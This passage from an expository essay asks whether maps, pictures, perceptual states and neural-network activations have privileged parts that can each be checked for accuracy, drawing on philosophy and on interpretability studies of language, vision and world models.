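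The answer probably depends on the map. Camp points out that if you sketch the way to a party and mark a petrol station before a left turn, nobody will assume it is the only one on the route. On a published navigation chart, a blank area is more likely to mean that nothing is there. If it does, any blank area can be wrong too, so checking only the markers is not enough.

### What could make one division correct?

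A problem much like the one about jigsaws arises for sentences. W. V. Quine observed in 1970 that two grammars can agree about every sentence of a language and still divide the sentences differently. One grammar might divide "John loves Mary" into "John" and "loves Mary", and another into "John loves" and "Mary". If both give the right meaning, it is not obvious what would make one rather than the other correct.

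Blumson uses an answer that Gareth Evans gave in 1981. Suppose a language has ten names and ten predicates, and therefore 100 sentences. One theory of the language has 20 rules, one for each word. Another has 100 rules, one for each sentence. Both theories assign the same meanings to the sentences, so choosing between them requires evidence about the speakers. If speakers have a separate ability for each word, someone who forgets what the name "Harry" means will stop understanding all ten sentences that contain it. If they learned each sentence separately, they could forget any one and still understand the other 99.

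However, damage alone can be misleading. *Interpreting Images*, the next chapter of Blumson's book, discusses a case from the philosopher Martin Davies. Someone's brain stores the meanings of the 100 sentences in 100 separate compartments, which happen to lie in ten rows and ten columns. All the sentences about Harry are in one row, and nutrients reach the compartments along the rows and columns. If the supply to that row fails, the person loses all ten sentences about Harry, just like someone who knew 20 rules. But suppose the person learns that one of these sentences is really about somebody else. They would revise only that sentence, while someone with a single rule for "Harry" would revise all ten. So Davies requires revisions, as well as losses, to spread in the right way.

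Blumson thinks that the same kind of evidence can pick out the right division of a map, but the explanation must avoid a regress. We could explain what a world map represents by what its two hemispheres represent, explain each hemisphere by its halves, and so on, without ever reaching a smallest part. To avoid this, Blumson proposes starting with medium-sized parts. On a map with contour lines, one rule might be that the smallest ring on a hill stands for a height of 500 m. A second might be that each ring stands for a height 50 m below that of the ring inside it, so the next rings stand for 450 m and 400 m. Together, these rules cover any number of rings without referring to a smallest part of the map.

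Blumson admits that such rules don't determine what smaller parts of the map represent, such as a short piece of a ring. *Depiction and Composition* deals with small parts differently. Someone who understands a world map can work out what it would represent if slightly more of it were blue. A theory with a separate rule for each coloured region could not explain this, because there are infinitely many possible regions. Blumson concludes that the right theory combines a rule for each colour with a coordinate system that assigns a place on Earth to every point on the paper. He argues that this choice is not arbitrary, since it follows from what a rational reader could work out from other maps.

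This seems to be a good answer to the charge that any analysis of a map is arbitrary, but it is less helpful to someone who wants basic parts to check. A rule such as "blue stands for ocean" is like the meaning of a word, not a piece of the map that could be true or false. The claim that a particular place is ocean can be true or false, but the coordinate system provides endlessly many such claims. So Blumson shows that a map can have a privileged structure without a smallest part, which refutes step 4 of the jigsaw argument but not step 3.

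### Parts that people recognise

Piotr Kozak's book *Thinking in Images* disputes an earlier step in the argument, the assumption that every piece of a picture is a picture. *Images, Canonical Decomposition, and Perceptual Recognition* (Vernazzani 2023) explains Kozak's view using Philippe de Champaigne's portrait of Saint Augustine. Kozak and Vernazzani think a random scrap of the portrait, like a random run of letters from a sentence, represents nothing.

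Kozak also holds that images have a canonical decomposition. On this account, an image provides rules by which a viewer can identify its subject, and its basic parts are whatever properties those rules pick out. These parts need not be lines or dots, and they can differ between contexts. Vernazzani finds the crucial passage somewhat obscure and suggests basing the division on perception instead. A picture's proper parts are then those in which viewers can pick something out, even if one viewer recognises an early printed book where another sees only a book or an object.

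Kozak's argument challenges only the claim that every part of a picture can be accurate or inaccurate, and it seems to go too far. A scrap that shows only a patch of the saint's clothing may be useless for recognising anything, but it could still have the wrong colour. Dividing a picture into parts that viewers can recognise is better than cutting it at random. But the division depends partly on the viewer, and people with different knowledge may divide the same portrait differently. The view is also less useful for maps, because a scrap of blue from the middle of an ocean can still be read with the key and the grid.

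### Parts of a perceptual state

If the division depends on whoever reads the picture, it makes sense to look for parts in the reader's mental states. In *Mental structures*, Lande (2020) asks what gives a mental state one set of constituents and not another. He answers that constituents affect which mental states can, cannot or must occur together. If nobody can see the shape of a mountain ridge without also seeing the shapes of its peaks, one explanation is that the representation of the ridge contains representations of the peaks.

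Lande takes his main example from research on how people see outlines. In 2004 Habak and colleagues showed people a wavy outline between a larger and a smaller one, and asked whether the middle outline differed from a circle. The surrounding outlines made this much harder when their bumps lined up with those on the middle one, but caused no difficulty otherwise. Changing the brightness or fine texture of the surrounding lines made little difference. Like many vision scientists, Lande concludes that people represent an outline by representing how its segments curve.

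Researchers test whether two features are represented separately by checking whether one can vary without the other. Gheorghiu and Kingdom did this in 2007 by having people stare at wavy lines before judging a test line. When the first lines differed only in the width of their curves, they changed how wide the test curves looked but not how high. Lines that differed only in height changed only the apparent height. So the visual system probably represents the width and height of a curve separately, and not just their ratio.

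The constituents of a representation can also constrain each other. An equilateral triangle can seem to point in any of three directions, but when people see several such triangles as a group, they have to see them all as pointing in parallel directions. One explanation is that the group has a single representation with no parts. Lande describes another, in which each triangle has its own representation and these can only combine into a group if their directions match. So the dependence between the triangles does not show that the representation has no parts.

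Similarly, the fact that the distance AC can't change alone doesn't show that a mental map of the four towns lacks constituents. The map might have one constituent for each town, and the constraint on distances might come from how those constituents combine.

This is a serious challenge to Fodor, who used perception as a central example of iconic representation. If Lande interprets the experiments correctly, some perceptual states do have a privileged division, and its parts can be wrong, as when a curve looks flatter than it is. Lande uses these results to illustrate a method, and his argument does not depend on them. The method leaves open whether there is a smallest part, since a curve divided into width and height, and further tests might divide it again. A representation of one curve may also never occur outside a representation of the whole outline, because the visual system seems to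 represent the curve's position relative to that outline.

### Pixels

A digital image has smallest parts. It consists of a finite number of pixels, each with one of a finite number of colours, and the image format marks them off from each other. This appears to refute the jigsaw argument, but it is doubtful whether a single pixel can be true or false about the scene.

*Digital Images* (Isaac 2017) starts from the fact that people resize images, print them and convert them to other formats, and treat the results as the same picture. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have brightness values of 98, 102, 101 and 99, and random noise changes them to 90, 110, 100 and 100 in another version of the image. Both sets average 100, so a program that shrinks the image by averaging will turn each set into the same single pixel. If both versions and the smaller copy show the same thing, the four original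 values were not each a claim about the scene.

Isaac turns this into a condition that two images must meet to have the same content. Let *c*_A and *c*_B be the functions that give the colour of each pixel in images A and B. Let *f* match the pixels of A with pixels of B, and let *g* match their colours, with both preserving order. Then there must be some non-zero δ and ε such that, for any pixel *a* in A,

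the distance between *c*_B(*f*(*a*)) and *g*(*c*_A(*a*)) is less than δ, with probability 1 − ε.

Each pixel in the copy should usually have roughly the colour we expect from the original. The δ allows for slight shifts in colour, and the ε for occasional stray pixels.

Isaac calls a representation compositional if the contents of its parts, together with their arrangement, determine the content of the whole, and inverse compositional if the content of the whole also determines the contents of its smallest meaningful parts. Isaac argues that images are always compositional, because swapping the wave and the mountain in Hokusai's *Great Wave off Kanagawa* would change what the print shows, but never inverse compositional, because many different arrangements of pixels show the same thing. Languages may have or lack either property.

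An image file can be read as a list of sentences about pixels, such as "pixel 1 has brightness 98". Each sentence is true or false and can change without the others. Enlarging the image changes the list completely, but the picture still shows the same wave, so these sentences are not the content of the picture.

On Isaac's account, step 2 of the jigsaw argument fails for digital images because cutting eventually produces pieces with no content of their own. But this doesn't give the images natural smallest parts. In the *Great Wave*, the topknots of the passengers in one boat are part of what the print shows, while a stray pixel is not. Detail stops mattering somewhere between those two sizes, but Isaac describes the difference as one of scale, not kind. Nothing in the image marks the exact size where this happens, and at any size near it you could cut the image in many ways.

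The result also depends on how people use the image. Suppose each pixel of a satellite image records the temperature of one square of ground. If a pixel shows 40 °C but the ground there is at 20 °C, that pixel is wrong, and a scientist can check it without looking at its neighbours. This scientist would not accept a smoothed copy as the same image, because smoothing would change the readings. Someone who only wants to see the outline of the coast could use the smoothed copy just as well, and for them a single wrong pixel would not make the picture wrong.

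## Do language networks hold map-like models?

Researchers can recover the locations of places from the activations of language networks trained only on text. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave place names, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", to the Llama-2 family of open language models. They recorded the activation at the last token of each name and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from these activations. They did the same for dates, using historical figures, works of entertainment and newspaper headlines.

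For the largest model, Llama-2-70b, the probes scored as follows on names that were not in their training data. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average.

| What the probe predicts | Names in the dataset | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Location, whole world | 39,585 | 0.91 |
| Location, United States | 29,997 | 0.86 |
| Location, New York City | 19,838 | 0.36 |
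| Year of death, historical figures | 37,539 | 0.84 |
| Release date, songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.89 |
| Publication date, news headlines | 28,389 | 0.75 |

More complicated probes did barely better (0.93 for the world), so a simple function is enough to read the coordinates. But the geography might still come from the probe. Suppose the network has only a yes-or-no feature for each country. A probe could multiply "is in France" by 46 and "is in Egypt" by 27, add the results, and get a roughly correct latitude for every French and Egyptian town, even though the network contains no geometry.

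To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left all the places in one country out of the probe's training data and then used the probe to locate them. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than the place itself. Leaving the country out raised this share from 7 per cent to 16 per cent for Llama-2-70b, where chance would be 50 per cent. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others, but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the layout belongs to the network and that the probe memorises only the conversion to latitude and longitude. They acknowledge that yes-or-no features for larger and smaller regions could produce the same result.

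### Where the layout comes from

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that probes can also find latitude and longitude in static word vectors, an older technique much simpler than a language model. Each word gets one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. Places further south, for example, have vectors more similar to those of "mozambican" and "dengue". Similarity to many individual words correlates with a place's coordinates, with correlations of up to 0.45.

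In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain map-like representations by how often words appear together. Writers mention nearby places together more often than distant ones, and the same is true of dates. For word vectors, they prove that this pattern produces circles for cyclic time, open curves for historical time and curved sheets for maps. Their predictions also held for a range of larger models. The curvature may explain why *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) found that longitude appears to be encoded non-linearly in models that turn whole texts into vectors.

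This means a map-like layout can appear even if nothing in the network uses it, so we have to look for evidence of use separately. The maps could still be real, since a language network has to get its geography from text somehow.

There is some evidence that Llama-2-7b uses its internal representation of dates. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single unit in the model whose value had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed the unit at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a famous work came out. Their test for places was cruder. When they set one location-sensitive unit to zero, the model became much worse at predicting the word "Europe" after a phrase about one of the tallest active volcanoes. This suggests that the unit matters for geography, but not that the model uses distances or directions.

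Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, went back to the same data and to Llama 2-7b with a better probe. An ordinary probe has a fixed target, such as the year. Modell's learns which functions of the year are easiest to read from the activations, and then finds a direction for each. If *z* is the year, *f*₁ to *f*_d are the functions and *u*₁ to *u*_d the directions, the network's representation of the year is

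φ(*z*) = *u*₁*f*₁(*z*) + *u*₂*f*₂(*z*) + … + *u*_d*f*_d(*z*)

As *z* runs from 1950 to 2020, φ(*z*) traces a curve. Researchers call a curve or surface a manifold when a represented quantity varies continuously along it. For 1,400 works, Modell added a multiple of φ(*z*) for a target year to the activation and checked what release date the model then gave. The model became more likely to give a year within two years of the target, especially when Modell intervened at layers 8 and 14. From layer 20 on, the change had no effect, presumably because the model had already used the information. Modell did not try this with places.

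The formula doesn't determine which directions to use, just as the toy weather network didn't determine which axes to use. Modell chose a rotation that made the functions as simple as possible, and the resulting functions separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. The same procedure on American places gave functions that picked out many individual states. Other rotations would work equally well, so these results don't show that "the 1970s" and "Texas" are the real parts. Latitude and longitude have no special status either, because the network represented another function of location more precisely than both.

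The pictures in these papers can also mislead. Gurnee and Tegmark's world map contains thousands of dots, but each dot comes from a separate run of the model on one name. The activation for "Los Angeles" is therefore more like an entry in an atlas's index than like the atlas's map, and a person could check it without looking at the entry for Cairo. The relation between the two cities appears in the network only if a text mentions both and some attention head compares their activations. Nobody has shown that a head does this for the cities in these experiments.

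### Days of the week on a circle

Some quantities need more than one number. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, asked when a feature with several dimensions is a genuine unit and when it is just several smaller features side by side. They call a feature reducible if, after some rotation, it splits in one of two ways:

- The pieces are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be.
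- The pieces are never active together, as with a separate yes-or-no feature for each breed of dog.

A feature that splits in neither way is irreducible. A circle is the standard example. If seven days lie evenly around a circle, Monday might be at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78). If you change only Monday's first number to 0.62, you get (0.62, 0), which is inside the circle and isn't any day. So the two numbers can't be checked separately, and the smallest unit that identifies the day is the position on the circle.

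Engels and colleagues found such circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, with the days and the months in calendar order. To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them problems like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 problems about days and 125 of 144 about months, while Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 solved only 8 and 10, although it has the circles too. A researcher can therefore read a layout in a network that can't use it for the task.

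In the two larger models, Engels and colleagues trained a probe to find the circle in the activation for the first day. They then moved the activation to the circle's point for another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the problems. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. So the circle carries enough information to specify the day for later layers.

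It is less clear whether points between the days represent anything. Engels and colleagues saw that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" towards Tuesday, as if the circle tracked time continuously through the week. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for each day, drew a smooth ring through the seven averages, and moved activations around it in equal steps at layer 2. The model's output hardly changed near each day, then changed quickly on the way to the next. Wurgaft and colleagues had seen smooth changes earlier in 2026, but they moved the activation at a late layer, where the remaining computation has little chance to make the changes more abrupt.

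Gupta and colleagues then looked for something that the gaps might represent:

- **Time of day.** Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.
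- **Uncertainty.** In "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved inwards towards the centre of the ring, and not along it from Monday to Tuesday.
- **Ordinary text.** In tens of thousands of excerpts from the web, activations for the same day were widely scattered. But most of the scatter came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven days together. Once Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shift, seven separate clusters remained.

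The weekday ring therefore looks more like a chess diagram than a map of a coastline. Neighbouring positions on the ring stand for neighbouring days, but you can't keep cutting it into smaller pieces that each represent something. Gupta and colleagues point out that days may be a special case because there are only seven, and that colours, which vary continuously, might behave differently. They also say that researchers do not yet fully understand what low sensitivity to small changes reveals about a representation.

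Another doubt is whether models do arithmetic with the circle. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 report by Feucht and colleagues that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle for the calculation. Llama apparently solves such problems by ordinary base-10 addition. This seems to conflict with Engels's interventions, but both could be right, because the interventions show only that later layers can get the starting day from the circle, not that those layers then find the answer by moving around it.

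### Counting characters to the end of a line

The clearest case of a network using a curved layout involves predicting line breaks. Many texts in a language model's training data have lines of fixed width, and to predict these texts the model must predict where each line will break. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published in October 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

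In the main example, lines can hold 50 characters and the current one has reached 42. The word "tin" would fit, but "aluminum" takes nine characters with its space, so the model should start a new line before it. The model receives only tokens, which aren't labeled with their length, so it has to compute how long the current line is, how much room is left, and whether the next word will fit.

Attention heads in a language model's first two layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. The average activations for totals of 1 to 150 form a twisted curve that lies almost entirely within six dimensions, though a linear probe can still read the total with an R² of 0.985. On a straight line, 150 points would either need some very large activations or be crowded together. Giving each total its own dimension would avoid both problems but take up 150 dimensions.

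**Measuring the room left.** The model has a second curve for the width of the previous lines. Certain attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, rotate one curve against the other. In a simplified version, both curves lie on a circle, with two degrees for each character, and a head turns the count forward by 10 degrees. A width of 50 characters, which is at 100 degrees, then lines up with a count of 45, since 90 + 10 = 100. A width of 80 lines up with a count of 75. So this head responds most strongly when five characters are left, whatever the width. This would not work with a straight line, because multiplying two positions along a line gives a larger product for larger numbers, with no peak at the right difference.

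One such head is not enough because, in the simplified version, it responds equally to a line with no characters left and a line with ten left, both five away from its peak. A second head that turns the count by 30 degrees responds more strongly to ten left than to none, so the two together can distinguish these cases. Haiku similarly uses several heads with different offsets.

Near the end of the network, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word are represented in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. Gurnee and colleagues used such a boundary to predict line breaks in real text. It ranked a random place with a break above a random place without one 91 per cent of the time.

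They also checked that the model relies on the curves. Deleting the six dimensions that hold the count made the model's predictions much worse only where a line break came next. Replacing the count of 42 with another count changed whether the model broke the line. They also produced a kind of optical illusion with the characters "@@", which mark a position in files that record changes to computer code. Some counting heads also respond to these characters, so inserting them into the ordinary sentence disrupted the prediction of the line break, although the line's length was the same. The illusion is good evidence that the count can be wrong about a specific fact, the length of the line.

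Each point on the count curve represents a single value, so claims such as "more than 40" and "fewer than 45" both depend on that value. But the count and the line width lie on different curves, and each can be checked against the text. At the end of the network, the room left on the line and the length of the next word are also nearly independent. A person could therefore check this small model one quantity at a time, though not one numerical claim at a time.

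Gurnee and colleagues suspect the mechanism is so tidy because line-breaking is common in training and the model is very good at it. They also chose a quantity they could measure exactly, and warn that the approach is hard to apply to concepts nobody knows how to put on a scale. So the result shows that a language network can use a map-like layout, but gives little evidence of how often networks do.

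### Maps learned from a prompt

The world map in Llama-2 is spread over thousands of separate runs, but a network can also build a layout of many things within a single text. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park and colleagues (2025) placed words on the points of a hidden graph, such as a four-by-four grid or a ring of ten points. The prompt was a walk through the graph, so each word was a neighbour of the one before it. The words' ordinary meanings did not reveal the arrangement. As the prompt got longer, the words' activations moved into the shape of the grid or ring.

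To measure the fit, Park and colleagues used a quantity called Dirichlet energy. In its basic form, it adds up the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words:

*E* = the sum, over all neighbouring pairs *i* and *j*, of ‖*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ‖²

Suppose the words apple, lamp and river stand in a row. If their activations are at 0, 1 and 2 along some direction, the energy is 1 + 1 = 2. If they are at 0, 2 and 1, the energy is 4 + 1 = 5, because lamp is farther from apple. Low energy therefore means that neighbouring words have activations that are close together. The energy would also be low, in fact zero, if all the words had the same activation, but then there would be no map. Park and colleagues rule out this extreme case because the energy never reached zero.

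This is closer to a real map than anything in the world-map experiments, because the layout holds for many things at once and a later token can draw on all of them. But a good layout does not guarantee that the model can use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) repeated the task with other graphs, including a five-by-five grid, and added a second test, which compares distances between activations with distances in the graph. Models generally passed both tests as the prompt grew, though some formed a good layout early and then lost it. Yet they often could not flexibly apply what they had learned.

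### What makes a layout about the world

Even a layout the network uses might not be about the world. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that listens in on telegraph messages between two people on separate islands. It learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually replies well enough to pass for one of the islanders. But it has never encountered a coconut, so Bender and Koller think it can't refer to one. A network that learns only from text seems to be in the same position.

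Williams argues that shared structure might solve this problem if the network exploits it, which requires two things:

1. **Causal sensitivity.** Later processing must respond to the relations between the internal states, much as Mallory requires. If the neurons in your brain happened to differ slightly in colour, their colours might match some pattern in the world, but nothing in your brain would respond to the differences.
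2. **Success relevance.** The better the internal structure matches the thing represented, the better the system must do its task. Distances between the states of a frog's brain might by chance match distances between asteroids, but this would not help the frog to catch flies.

The second condition is the harder one for language models, because a layout that matches the world usually also matches patterns in text. For example, Warsaw is in Poland, and the two names often appear together in sentences. If the model succeeds only because its layout matches patterns in text, the match with geography is a side effect. The findings of Karkada and colleagues strengthen this worry, because they suggest that the statistics of text alone can produce map-like layouts.

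Williams thinks that what counts as success for a language model depends on how it was trained. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed. A model trained only to predict text would still succeed by answering "Warsaw", since people would go on writing that. But many models are trained further using people's ratings of their answers for honesty, among other things. This training rewards answers for being true, so "Warsaw" would be a failure for these models. Williams thinks there is more reason for them to develop structures about the world, but that even a pure text predictor might do so as a step towards predicting what people write.

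Williams proposes an experiment to settle the question in a particular case. Australia's capital is Canberra, but writers probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match either the real country-capital pairs or the country-city pairs most common in text, and see which change improves the model's performance more.

Nobody has yet done exactly this, but Chen and colleagues came closest in 2023. They pushed the activations for cities away from the positions that a probe linked with the cities' real coordinates. Two small models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, became significantly worse at naming the country each city was in. Pushing the activations towards the right positions helped only slightly. Williams has reservations because Chen and colleagues scored the answers by geographical truth, although both models had learned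 only to predict words, and because they did not try the rival adjustment based on word statistics.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) require more than Williams does. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they argue that, outside a few special domains, shared structure can't fix what a representation refers to unless the system also has suitable causal and historical connections with the thing referred to.

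The character count in Haiku avoids most of this dispute because it represents a fact about the text itself. Later layers respond to it, and the model predicts line breaks better when the count is right. The year curve in Llama 2 seems to meet the first condition, but Modell's experiment can't show whether it tracks when songs came out or which years people write next to their titles. The difference may not matter much to an auditor while the two agree, but it matters when a popular belief is false, because the same internal state would then accurately represent what people write and still be wrong about the world.

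### One map or many rules?

All these experiments look in the activations for a layout that researchers expected, so they could succeed even if the network as a whole had no single consistent map. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, therefore tested behaviour instead. They trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan and checked whether the models' predictions were consistent with a single map.

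Suppose one taxi goes a block north and then a block east, and another starts at the same place and goes a block east and then a block north. Both arrive at the same corner, so the same routes are open from there. A model with a single map of the streets should allow the same continuations after both journeys. It should also distinguish journeys that end at different corners.

Vafa and colleagues measured whether one of the models, trained on random journeys, treated journeys to the same corner alike. It scored 100 per cent when they compared only the next turn, but 50 per cent when they compared complete continuations. The next-turn test is too easy because the same few turns are legal at many corners, so a model could confuse two corners and still get the next turn right nearly every time.

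Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast among models that play Othello. They let each model play but sometimes replaced its chosen move with another legal one. A model trained on artificial games still played almost perfectly, but one trained on championship games failed immediately. Championship players seldom make bad moves, so the second model probably never had to track the boards that follow such moves.

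This supports what some researchers call the bag of heuristics view. On this view, a network that plays a game well may contain hundreds of rough local rules and nothing that counts as a model of the board. One rule might be that if a player has just taken a corner, the pieces beside it probably belong to that player. Each rule works in positions common in training, and together the rules usually give the right answer. A probe could then recover most of the board by adding up the rules' results, much as it could build a world map from yes-or-no features for countries.

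In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues asked whether a model needs Newton's physics to predict orbits well. They trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets, and its predictions were very accurate. They then trained it further, on a small set of examples, to predict the force on a planet at each point. This should have been easy to learn if the model had organised its knowledge of orbits around forces. But it predicted the forces badly, and when they looked for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got a nonsensical law of gravity.

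These failures may result from how the models were built. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examined the orbit model and found that its inputs divided space into small bins, each with its own token. Neighbouring points on either side of a boundary had unrelated tokens, so the network had to learn that they were close together. It learned this so poorly that linear probes could not recover the true layout of space from its representations of the tokens. The study found that a transformer can learn Newtonian physics if its design favours smoothness in space and attention to the recent past. How much of the past a model received as input also determined which physics it learned. This is plausible, because someone with a long record of a planet's positions can fit an ellipse to it, as Kepler did, while someone with only the last few positions has to work out how the planet is accelerating.

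The Othello results allow a similar reply, since the model trained on artificial games passed the test that the model trained on championship games failed. So transformers can learn one consistent model of a small world if their training covers it thoroughly. A general language model may not do so for geography or history, because its training covers some places and periods far better than others. Llama-2-70b's weak map of New York City, with an R² of 0.36, is consistent with this uneven coverage.

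A language model could also hold something between one map and a bag of rules. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that language models represent places with a mesh of reference points at several scales. Each place would be a weighted mixture of the nearest points, perhaps first among continents and then among countries. Such a mesh would have real parts, but they would not be independent. For example, if the model placed a town halfway between reference points at 40 and 50 degrees north, the town's latitude in the model would be 45. Moving the second point to 60 would move the town to 50, and would also move every other place that depends on that point.

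A patchwork of separate rules may not be easier to check than one large map, even though each patch could be wrong without affecting the others. Many of the patches would be rules of the form "if this, then probably that", which aren't claims about where anything is now. Patches can also conflict. Suppose a network answers driving questions with a patch that puts towns A and C 5 km apart, and hiking questions with another that puts them 6 km apart. The network then has no single representation of the distance. An auditor who tested only the driving questions would find a correct distance and could easily miss the other one.

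## Do vision networks hold picture-like models?

If any network holds a model whose parts stand for parts of a scene, it is probably a vision network. Its input images already contain the spatial arrangement of the scene, and its early layers keep that arrangement, whereas a language network has to infer how places are arranged from what people write about them. The later layers of a vision network may not keep the arrangement, because they mix information from the whole image.

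### Grids that follow the image

A convolutional network slides small filters over an image and applies the same weights at every position. Suppose a row of pixels has the brightness values 1, 1, 1, 9, 9, and a filter subtracts each pixel from the one to its right. The results are 0, 0, 8, 0, and the 8 marks an edge. If the edge moves one pixel to the left, so does the 8.

The activations therefore form a grid over the image. The left half of the grid records the edges in the left half of the image, so the layer satisfies Fodor's picture principle almost by design. The match gets looser in later layers because each position depends on a larger area of the image. With 3-by-3 filters, a position in the first layer depends on a 3-by-3 square of pixels, one in the second layer on a 5-by-5 square, and one in the tenth on a 21-by-21 square.

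A vision transformer mixes information faster. It cuts the image into square patches and keeps an activation for each. DINOv2, a family of vision transformers from 2023 trained on unlabeled images, can cut an image into 37 rows of 37 patches. Attention lets every patch take information from every other, so after a single layer the activation for a patch of sky may depend on a boat in the opposite corner. Information about a patch's position comes only from a code that the network adds to each patch at the start. Without it, attention would give two identical patches identical results, as Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*

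But an activation can depend on the whole image and still be about one patch. You need a plain grey patch's surroundings to tell whether it is a nearby wall or a distant cliff, but you learn a fact about the patch. So the test is whether probes and interventions at one position in the grid work for the matching region of the image.

### Depth inside an image generator

An early test of this kind used Stable Diffusion, a network that turns a written description into an image by starting with random noise and removing some of it at each step. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, asked whether version 1, which learned from images without depth information, represents how far away things are. They generated images in 15 steps and kept 617 of them. One vision model then estimated the relative depth of the pixels, and another marked the main object.

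The probes were linear and took activations from the network's attention layers as input. In some of these layers the activations form a 16-by-16 grid, so each position covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels in the finished image. Each probe used the same weights at every position and predicted a block's depth from the activation at that position alone. This makes it a fairly direct test of whether parts of the grid represent parts of the scene.

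Chen and colleagues scored the outlines of the main object with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that two shapes share divided by the sum of their areas, so a perfect match scores 1. At the last step the probes averaged 0.85, while probes on a randomised copy of the network never exceeded 0.30. The average depth error was 0.47, compared with at least 0.95 for the randomised copy.

The layout also appeared early. The probe could outline the main object at step 2, when the image still looks like noise to a person. It found the layout of a hotel room by step 5, while the model that supplied the depth labels couldn't find it in the unfinished image until step 11. So the depth map was not just a copy of something already visible.

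Chen and colleagues then tested whether the network uses these maps. They shifted the outline of the main object by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically, adjusted the activations until the probe's output matched the new outline, and let the network finish the image. Over 1,855 trials, the object in the finished image overlapped the new outline with a median score of 0.69, compared with 0.46 if the object had stayed where it was. Shifting the depth map also worked, reducing the median error from 1.02 to 0.63.

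The network's convolutional layers gave weaker results than its attention layers, and improved only where the grid had shrunk to 8 by 8, so that a single filter could cover much of the image. This fits the example of the grey patch, since a network needs the surroundings to work out the depth of one place.

These experiments show that pieces of the grid can represent pieces of the scene correctly or incorrectly. They give less evidence about whether the pieces are independent of each other, because the researchers moved whole objects or whole depth maps and never a single block. In a few handmade examples, they copied one object's depth into another part of the map, and a second object appeared there. Moving one block of a chair five metres behind the rest would be a harder test, and the generator might well fail to draw the result.

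### Networks that predict what happens next

Stable Diffusion makes one image at a time, but a network that predicts video or controls an agent has to carry a state from one moment to the next. In *World Models* (2026), a survey of such systems, Zidan, Pan and colleagues sort them partly by the form of this state. Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *One Lens, Many Worlds*, describe three of the main forms:

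| System | Form of the state | Can the system turn it back into an image? |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | A recurrent activation plus a random part, which is continuous in version 1 and consists of discrete categories from version 2 | Yes |
| IRIS | Codes from a learned list | Yes |
| I-JEPA | Predicted activations, called embeddings | No |

The last column matters for checking because a person can turn a Dreamer or IRIS state into a picture and look for mistakes, although the picture may leave out things that the state contains. I-JEPA has no decoder, so people have to read its state with probes or similar tools. Challagundla and colleagues built WorldModelLens, software that can run the same probes and interventions on all three kinds of system. They have demonstrated the full set of analyses only on I-JEPA, so we don't yet have a comparison of how cleanly the three forms divide into parts.

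Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, compared what such states get right. They trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, a member of the JEPA family, on three simple tasks, such as controlling a pole on a moving cart. They then trained probes to recover positions and velocities from the states, and compared the errors with those of probes trained on shuffled answers. The errors were mostly 0 to 7 per cent as large for positions and 3 to 22 per cent as large for velocities. The probes were small neural networks rather than linear functions, so they may have done some of the computation themselves.

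The picture principle is hard to apply to velocity. You can cut the pole out of a frame, but no piece of a single frame represents how fast the pole is falling. A network has to work out the speed from several frames and store it in some other way. A control model could therefore represent positions in a picture-like way, but not velocities.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also tested whether the models' states change over time as the world does. They had each model predict its future states, then compared these with the states it formed from what actually happened. None of the models' predictions matched well. When the models learned the cart task from images, their predictions diverged from the real path within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could still earn high rewards.

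Work on larger video models raises similar doubts. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider cite a study by Motamed and colleagues in which video generators produced very realistic images but violated basic physical principles. They also cite Joseph and colleagues, who probed the layers of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 for physical quantities but did not test predictions of the future.

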